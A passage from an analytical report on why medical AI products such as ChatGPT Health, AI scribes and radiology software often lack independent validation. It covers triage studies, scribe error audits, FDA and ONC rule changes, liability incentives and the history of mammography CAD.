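OpenAI also took longer than planned to release ChatGPT Health. In January it expected to open the product to all users "in the coming weeks", but the general release came more than six months later and only in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a redesign before the release. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the special health section, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. The company didn't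 attribute the delay to safety testing. A company rushing to beat its rivals would probably have moved faster, but OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than a start-up would. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about health, so the delay affected the connection to medical records more than access to medical advice.

According to Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. That number almost certainly refers to people asking ChatGPT about health in general, since most users were still on a waiting list for the new product.

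### The test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, began testing the chatbot two days after its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 prompts, which they entered between January 9 and 11. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

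For each prompt, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct level in advance. The chatbot did well on cases in the middle of the scale, choosing correctly for 93% of those that needed a doctor within weeks. But it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where staying at home was correct, and its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies.

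News reports focused on the 52% figure, which is based on 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The next table shows how many emergencies the chatbot missed.

| | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In ketoacidosis, the chatbot made mistakes only when it had the lab results, which it sometimes described as mild or reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot missed none of them in 128 responses. Across both sets, it missed about one emergency in six, compared with one in two in the first set alone. We can't tell from either figure how often it would fail real patients, because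 the researchers didn't choose the cases to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection is partly fair, because the prompt made the chatbot pick a level without asking any questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected real conversations to go no better, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

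Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, so they gave the same vignettes to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results for the four emergency vignettes follow.

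| How they asked | Emergencies given less urgent advice |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17% |
| Original wording, free to answer in prose | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, free to answer in prose | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |

OpenAI was therefore right that the format has a large effect, but the more natural format made the results look worse, partly because of how the answers were scored. When the models answered freely, they often gave conditional advice, such as to check blood sugar now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the reading is high. The scale has no level for such advice, and the AI models that scored the answers placed it under "24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers judged 20 safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency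 department.

This makes the 52% a poor estimate of how dangerous the chatbot was. It doesn't show that the chatbot was safe, because a frightened patient may not follow a conditional plan or may stop reading after the first line. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. That would test OpenAI's objection more fairly than either study did.

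The format matters less for another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, which concerns only whether a banner appeared. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal lab results. People don't usually mention lab results when they are suicidal, but OpenAI built the product to read medical records, so it could have access to such results anyway.

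Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 responses from each model in high-risk cases, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough. Because these were general chatbots tested on different cases, the improvement over ChatGPT Health could be smaller or larger than it looks. Users also can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 psychiatric emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent, each time with high confidence.

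### Do trials of AI scribes measure accuracy?

AI scribes have stronger evidence than health chatbots in one respect, because researchers have tested them in randomized trials with working doctors. But these trials mostly measured whether scribes help doctors, not whether the notes are accurate.

In the UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or no scribe. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The savings were small, at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and five for DAX, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of hospital technology, reports that doctors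 using either scribe said their well-being improved, and that DAX users also reported a lower workload. The results apply to the versions on sale during the trial, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

A second randomized trial introduced a scribe to groups of clinicians at different times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe saved about 22 minutes of paperwork a day and reduced exhaustion without lowering the quality of notes. A larger but non-randomized study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system that took part, called the time savings modest and unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

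The UCLA researchers surveyed doctors about errors but didn't compare the notes with what people said during the visit, which is necessary to find out whether the notes are accurate. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *One note in three*. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and others were scenarios the researchers had written. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two other AI reviewers then tried to reject each suspected error on any defensible ground. At least one error survived this review in 31% of the notes.

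Many of these errors involved allergies or medications. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash as if someone had examined it.

Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI, which gives him an interest in finding faults. But an outside clinician checked 12 of the errors and agreed that all 12 were errors. Fox and colleagues also measured how much their method affected the result. When they gave an AI reviewer lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error.

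Error rates for AI scribes also need to be compared with those for doctors, who make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In another study they cite, raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes with those of 18 human note-takers and scored the AI notes lower in every category. Scribes may therefore save doctors some effort but make notes less accurate, and doctors can limit the errors only by checking each note carefully.

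Companies can't easily use another AI to do that checking. In audits by human reviewers, 54% to 86% of the errors were omissions, where the scribe left out something the patient or doctor had said. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, reported that AI judges performed close to chance at detecting omissions. A company that relied on AI judges could therefore report a low error rate while missing the most common kind of error.

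### What Ontario's government did with the errors it found

Buyers can test products even when regulators don't. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the Canadian province chose the AI scribes it recommends to doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 companies. During the selection, evaluators tested the products on two simulated visits. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, a news article, nine products invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, 17 missed important details, and every product had at least one problem.

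Two visits were enough to show that errors were common, though not which scribe is best. The province approved the products anyway. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reports that the selection process gave relatively little weight to the notes' accuracy. The auditor also criticized the lack of a rule requiring doctors to confirm they had checked each note. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded that humans were still part of the process.

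*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, an article by doctors in Healthy Debate, argues that the province's reliance on companies' self-reports mattered more than the invented information. Eleven of the 20 companies had supplied no outside audit reports or security certificates. Those documents mainly concern data security, so they wouldn't have shown whether the notes were accurate, but their absence suggests that the province didn't insist on any independent evidence.

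Buyers in Ontario could see quality, at least roughly, but gave it little weight, so buyers' inability to see quality is not the only possible explanation for skipped testing. A company that spent a year making its notes more accurate would have gained little, and might have scored lower than rivals that spent the year on features worth more points. A large buyer could fix this fairly simply by changing its scoring, without waiting for a new law.

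### A test in Kenyan clinics and a dispute in Texas

OpenAI has taken part in a large study in clinics, though not of ChatGPT Health. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and tested a tool that checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better.

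The Penda study involved real patients, so it is more informative than a benchmark, but it wasn't independent because OpenAI helped run it. It shows that a leading AI developer can test a medical tool in clinics while competing intensely with other developers. It is weaker evidence that competition doesn't discourage testing, because OpenAI didn't have to delay a major product to wait for the results.

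Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarized patients' conditions. It advertised its own accuracy figures, including a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures if it advertises them.

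Fox and colleagues' results show why outsiders have trouble judging the dispute. A rate of severe hallucinations depends on what counts as severe and who decides, and those choices could change the figure enormously without anyone falsifying data. The settlement also cost the company little directly, because the state demanded no money. In the two-company example, the exposure penalty would therefore have come mostly from lost sales and bad publicity.

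### Can trials keep up with new models?

The argument that products change before trials finish is especially strong for chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. By July, it was using GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users' health questions. UCLA collected its data on AI scribes in about two months but didn't publish the results until ten months later.

Quick independent tests can still keep up with releases. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their data in three days. More than six months passed between OpenAI's limited and general releases, enough time for outsiders to repeat that study many times with better questions. OpenAI already runs its own health tests on new models, and an independent group with early access could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access to test for other risks.

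Trials can also remain useful after a model changes. They show whether busy doctors check a scribe's notes and whether patients follow a chatbot's advice, and those habits probably change more slowly than the software. Quick tests can't measure these habits and have other weaknesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a change of format could triple the apparent error rate, and a developer might train its models on test questions once they are public. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick tests on every major version and slower trials of how people use the product.

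For that to work, customers need to know which version they have. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could only give the dates they collected the notes. A hospital that reads their study can't tell whether its own scribe has changed since then. Rapid development is a poor excuse for leaving out version numbers, since publishing them would cost a company almost nothing.

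### The FDA's request for comments

In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device makers sent hundreds of responses. Groups representing providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products. These groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the products, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

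There is a case for making developers responsible for evaluation, since they know the most about their models and a small clinic can't be expected to audit an AI scribe. Doing so would also reverse the position Epic took on its sepsis model, when it told hospitals that validation was their job. But it wouldn't by itself make evaluation independent, and the evidence released with this year's launches already came from the developers. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who wasn't involved in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's press release that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that health chatbots may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

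Companies that sell to the public have so far left some of the checking to users. When OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT, it encouraged people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with a health care provider. That advice is sensible for someone reading about cholesterol, but it helps less in an emergency, when the person is deciding whether to see a doctor at all.

New FDA rules for generative AI devices might not change this, because they would apply only to products that count as devices, and most scribes and health chatbots currently don't. Unless the FDA or Congress changes the definition of a device, a company could avoid the rules by describing its product as a source of information or a way to write notes.

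## Do regulators and hospitals make up for the missing tests?

The shortage of external validation would matter less if regulators or hospitals found a product's faults before they harmed patients. The FDA could ask for better evidence, and hospitals could test the software on their own records before using it. But in 2026 the US government loosened its rules on software that advises doctors and decided to end a requirement that suppliers disclose how they tested their models. It did refuse a company's request to skip some device reviews.

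### The FDA's guidance on decision support

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. The law exempts this software from device review if it meets four conditions, one of which concerns the recommendations it gives. In 2022 the FDA interpreted that condition strictly, treating a program as a device if it gave doctors a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it estimated a patient's risk of a particular disease. One reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions.

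According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the FDA still doesn't say that such programs meet the condition, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules against some of them. The FDA can withdraw this policy, called enforcement discretion, without a new law. The guidance gives examples of software that predicts heart attacks and other cardiovascular events.

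| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain | No review expected |
| Does the same but adds genetic data with no established relevance | Subject to FDA oversight |
| Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Needs review before sale |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA doesn't say how far ahead a model must predict to avoid review. A company whose model predicts readmission within 30 days, for example, would have to guess whether it needs review.

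Regulators still treat software that analyzes medical images as a device, along with software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm. But urgency is a poor guide to how well a model works on new patients. Epic's end-of-life model lost far more accuracy in outside tests than its deterioration model, although deterioration is the more urgent problem.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA has deregulated. The law firm Covington writes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and "does not represent a fundamental deregulatory shift". Gonzalez and Newberger see a broader reading of the exemption and question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated may endanger patients.

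The two readings are compatible because Covington judges the framework as a whole, while Gonzalez and Newberger look at which products can now avoid review. The second reading matters more for validation, since the FDA sees no evidence of accuracy for a product it doesn't review. The exemption still depends on whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but such a review is a weak substitute for a test. A surgeon could have known every input to EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, without realizing how much it had come to overstate the risk of death. The FDA now accepts a more general explanation of how the software works, which protects companies' trade secrets but gives doctors less to check.

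### Staff losses at the FDA

The FDA has also lost some of the people who examined the devices it does review. In early 2025, its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability had about 40 AI scientists. Reuters reports that about 15 of them were laid off or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which worked on policy for AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

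A former employee told Reuters that the scientists tried to "break" AI models by running them in many clinical situations and checking whether their accuracy declined over time. This work was especially useful because companies run or pay for most of the tests that the FDA sees. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since the cuts.

These accounts come from insiders, some of them former employees, who don't identify any faulty device that got through because of the cuts. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting AI experts. The agency still authorized hundreds of AI devices in 2025, but that doesn't show whether reviewers examined each one as closely as they would have with more help.

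### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which sells software for reading X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from 510(k) review. Under the exemption, the FDA would have stopped reviewing some software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them or moves urgent scans up the queue.

The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, describes the terms in its comments to the FDA. A company with an earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have released further products without another 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their staff.

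The company mainly argued that American patients are missing out. Its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of what is routine in Europe, the UK and the Asia-Pacific region. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. A product that looks for more than 100 findings at once might catch a disease that an overworked radiologist would miss. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company also said in its petition that manufacturers often limit what their products do in the United States to get them cleared.

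A shortage of radiologists is a good reason to want useful software sooner, but wide use abroad doesn't show that the software helps patients. The 1% figure also doesn't show that regulation is the main obstacle, because American hospitals have had hundreds of cleared radiology products to choose from, and Medicare pays separately for very few AI devices.

Radiologists in the American College of Radiology, who would use the products, objected that one clearance doesn't show that a company can build a good product for a different body part or type of scan. They also feared that too many new products would arrive at once for the FDA to find and correct problems in time. The exemption would also have removed the 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information about how these devices perform.

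The College suggested conditions rather than asking the FDA to reject the petition outright. One was that companies take part in an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. The College named its own registry, Assess-AI, as one example, so it had an interest in the proposal, but a shared registry could still reveal failures that no single hospital would notice.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition. RSNA (2026) warned that AI can miss a tumor or put an urgent scan too low in the queue without any visible malfunction. It also reported that many radiology practices find models don't perform as expected on their own patients. RSNA gave no figures, but this claim fits the external tests in which most image-reading algorithms did worse on new data.

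The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. It had received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency rejected the idea that an earlier clearance proves a company can be trusted with the next product. A clearance shows that one device was equivalent to another. The company might not use the same methods again, and methods that suit one task may not suit another.

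The FDA supported this with its own records. It looked at every 510(k) application over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put all of them on hold, each time partly because of problems with the company's performance testing or the results. In many cases the company already had clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai took the same statistic as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. If every applicant fails at first, including experienced ones, the agency may be asking for too much or not explaining its requirements clearly. But companies may also submit weak evidence first and do more only when the FDA objects. The statistic doesn't show which explanation is right, and a hold is a request for more information, not a final rejection. Still, the statistic is hard to reconcile with the claim that experienced companies would have tested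 enough without a review.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product stopped working well. The FDA disagreed, using breast screening as an example. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy. By the time anyone discovers a pattern of false alarms, many women may have had unnecessary procedures.

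Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to change what evidence it accepts. In a multi-reader study, several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. These studies are expensive, and the company would often replace them with tests of the software alone. It also wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries. This could encourage external validation, since a hospital in London, for example, may have played no part in building the product. But results from London might not apply in rural Texas, and testing the software alone can't show whether radiologists trust it too much.

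The petition is a clear case of a company asking for speed and a regulator refusing. It is weaker evidence of a race between companies, because Harrison.ai compared countries and didn't complain that a rival was getting ahead. If the FDA had agreed, its decision might have started such a race. A company could have skipped later reviews after its first clearance, so every company would have had more reason to rush for that clearance.

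The denial kept 510(k) review in place, but that review is a limited check because it doesn't generally require external validation. The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, which describe future updates in advance so that companies can make them without a new application. RSNA wants the FDA to make these plans mandatory and let hospitals report problems with updated products directly to the agency.

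### The end of the disclosure rule

Hospitals can judge a product more easily if they know how the company tested it. Since January 2025, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required this information for many models built into health record systems. ONC certifies the record software that hospitals need for some Medicare programs. Its *Decision support interventions* says the rule covers predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of certified software.

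Developers have to give users 31 facts about each tool, together often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage each tool's risks.

ONC is about to end both requirements. It issued a new rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, and the change takes effect on December 28. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency significantly scaled back the overhaul it proposed in December 2025. The final rule still removes model cards.

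According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. The government expects the whole rule, which also removes many older technical requirements, to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters said the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not doctors treating patients.

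Low use by clinicians is poor evidence that the cards were useless. A committee deciding whether to buy the model has time to read about training data, even if a nurse answering an alarm does not.

The cards also had a serious weakness, because the rule required companies to disclose their tests but not to run better ones. A hospital could have learned from a card that Epic had used billing codes to build its first sepsis model, but somebody there would still have had to understand why that mattered.

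ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA doesn't review many of the tools in record systems, and its January guidance increased that number. Nonalgorithmic writes that the discrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools. A model that is equally inaccurate for everyone might not violate that rule.

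Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital system may have the lawyers and bargaining power to get them, while a small hospital that depends on one supplier may have to accept what the supplier offers.

### How many hospitals test for themselves

Many hospitals run their own tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients.

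ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, with about four in five hospitals testing for accuracy and three in four for bias. But the hospitals were reporting on their own testing, and one that checked a single model for a month could have given the same answer as one that checks every model each year.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The hospitals least able to test are therefore the most likely to depend on a supplier's claims. The American College of Radiology makes the same point about radiology, where practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It writes that large institutions may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices will rely on manufacturers' assurances.

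A small hospital faces obstacles besides money. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60% of cases at each of two hospitals, and 5% of patients at each have sepsis.

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in a year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cases the model catches | 30 | 600 |
| Plausible range for its true sensitivity | 46% to 72% | 57% to 63% |

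After a year of careful testing, the small hospital still couldn't tell whether the model misses about a quarter of cases or more than half. It would learn more by combining its results with those of similar hospitals, which is one argument for a shared registry.

### Europe's AI Act

European law may eventually require more from companies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess. Developers must train and test such a device on representative data, taking into account where people will use it. They must also state how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it.

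Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The act originally set a date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act under which most of the duties wouldn't apply to them directly. The original rules come closer to requiring external validation than anything in the 510(k) process, because a company would have to consider whether its data match the hospitals it sells to. But even those rules would let the company do its own testing and wouldn't require anyone independent to check it.

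### Monitoring after sale

A regulator that lets products onto the market with little testing could still catch the bad ones later, but the FDA doesn't think current monitoring is good enough to replace review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons for rejecting the Harrison.ai petition. The FDA's injury database is also little help because its reports are so often incomplete.

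The FDA has begun to look for a better way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop one. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time. ECRI has also opened its existing system for reporting device problems to reports about AI.

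This could supply the usage figures that injury reports lack. But Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals, so it is too early to know how many products the project will cover.

He also questioned how much protection hospitals get from having a person check the AI's work. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray, but the doctor may only glance at it, and the hospital won't know how often doctors catch serious errors unless it audits their checks.

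Medicare's experience with another kind of AI shows what an audit can reveal. Medicare is testing a program in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records that Nonalgorithmic describes, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the share to 84%, overturning more than half of the AI's refusals. This software judges requests for payment, so the figures aren't evidence about diagnostic tools. But nobody could have calculated them if Medicare hadn't recorded both the AI's decisions and the reviewers'. The public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

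Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The request is reasonable for a program that measures bone age, but less so for one that determines which patients a doctor sees first.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

Companies would have more reason to test if they had to pay for the harm their products cause, but it is often unclear whether they would have to. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a contract lets a company market a tool as helping doctors make decisions, then blame the doctor when the tool is wrong.

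The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change this. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an AMA brief that gives doctors, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities for preventing harm. In November 2026, the AMA also called for laws that would protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. It wants developers to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It also says that hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

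The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from the change, and complete protection could make them less careful about checking the software. But its main argument is sound, because a doctor can't be expected to notice that a model used an outdated diagnosis or learned from the wrong labels, while the developer could find such faults by testing.

Liability can determine whether a company validates its product. In the two-company example, a monopolist skipped validation when the exposure penalty was below 10, and companies with a rival skipped it when the penalty was below 35. Those numbers were invented, as are the ones below.

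| | Chance of being found out | Company's loss | Exposure penalty | Who skips validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all the harm | 10% | 200 | 20 | Only companies with a rival |
| Its contract passes 160 of the loss to doctors and hospitals | 10% | 40 | 4 | Everyone |
| It pays for everything, and monitoring doubles the chance of discovery | 20% | 200 | 40 | Nobody |

In the second row, weak liability alone is enough to explain the missing test. The last row shows that monitoring and liability work better together, because a court can't make a company pay for a failure nobody has noticed.

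Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged more for untested products, but a flat premium would do little to encourage testing. The law may also be moving in the AMA's direction without new legislation. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Few of those decisions seem to concern clinical software so far, so a medical AI company can't easily predict what a failure would cost it.

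### Do regulators compete on speed?

Regulators may feel some of the same pressure as companies. If one country approves products quickly, companies may launch there first, and politicians elsewhere may ask why their own patients have to wait. Harrison.ai used this argument when it compared Chicago and Houston with Sydney and London.

American officials talk about competition, though they often mean competition between companies. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the new rule, predicts that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market for record software, and also speaks of cementing "American leadership and competitiveness". When Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the January guidance, he said that investors want predictability. For products that don't claim to be medical grade, he said, "let's let doctors choose from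 a competitive marketplace". *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA made the changes without first seeking public comment.

A competitive market rewards accuracy only if doctors can tell which products are accurate. ONC's rule may give hospitals more products to choose from, but it also removes some of the information they need to choose well.

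It isn't clear that rivalry with other countries caused any of these changes. The Trump administration has pursued deregulation across the government, and ONC cites presidential orders on deregulation. The European Commission's proposals to delay or reduce the AI Act's requirements could reflect a fear of falling behind, but companies had also complained about having to follow two sets of rules for the same device.

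Whatever the motive, looser oversight makes it less likely that anyone will discover a bad product, which lowers the penalty a company can expect for selling one. If the FDA doesn't review a risk score and its developer doesn't have to publish a model card, the main danger to the company is that a hospital or university will test the score and publish the result. That took about three years with Epic's first sepsis model.

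A regulator can refuse to join such a race if its market is too valuable for companies to ignore. Harrison.ai says its software can detect hundreds of findings, but in the United States it has clearance for 13 uses. The company still sells there and is applying for more clearances. The FDA's caution may deprive American patients of some tools that work, and without better tests nobody can say how many.

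## When do companies test thoroughly, and what made them do it?

A theory of why companies skip testing should also explain the products that somebody tested thoroughly. In breast screening, one generation of software spread through American clinics with little evidence that it helped, while a later product went through a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden.

### Mammography software in the United States

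Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides which marks to follow up. The FDA approved the first such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, ImageChecker's developers had trained it on only several hundred cases.

The ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, so loose rules alone can't explain what followed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supporting evidence as laboratory studies that measured how well CAD marked cancers on selected mammograms. A program can mark cancers well without helping a radiologist find more of them.

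Few clinics wanted CAD at first. In 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a review of AI in radiology, attributes this rise to the payment, which the government meant as a remedy for a shortage of mammography specialists. By 2016 more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

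The first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics came out nine years after the FDA approved it. Fenton, Taplin, Carney and their colleagues compared mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, seven of which began using CAD during that period. A US National Institutes of Health press release, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), reports that facilities using CAD called back 32% more women for further tests and did 20% more biopsies. The rate of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before the seven facilities adopted CAD to 4.20 afterwards.

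Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, and followed the women for up to a year to find cancers the radiologists had missed.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (2007 study) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity (2015 study) | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity (2015 study) | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms (2015 study) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
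| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways (2015 study) | 89.6% | 83.3% |

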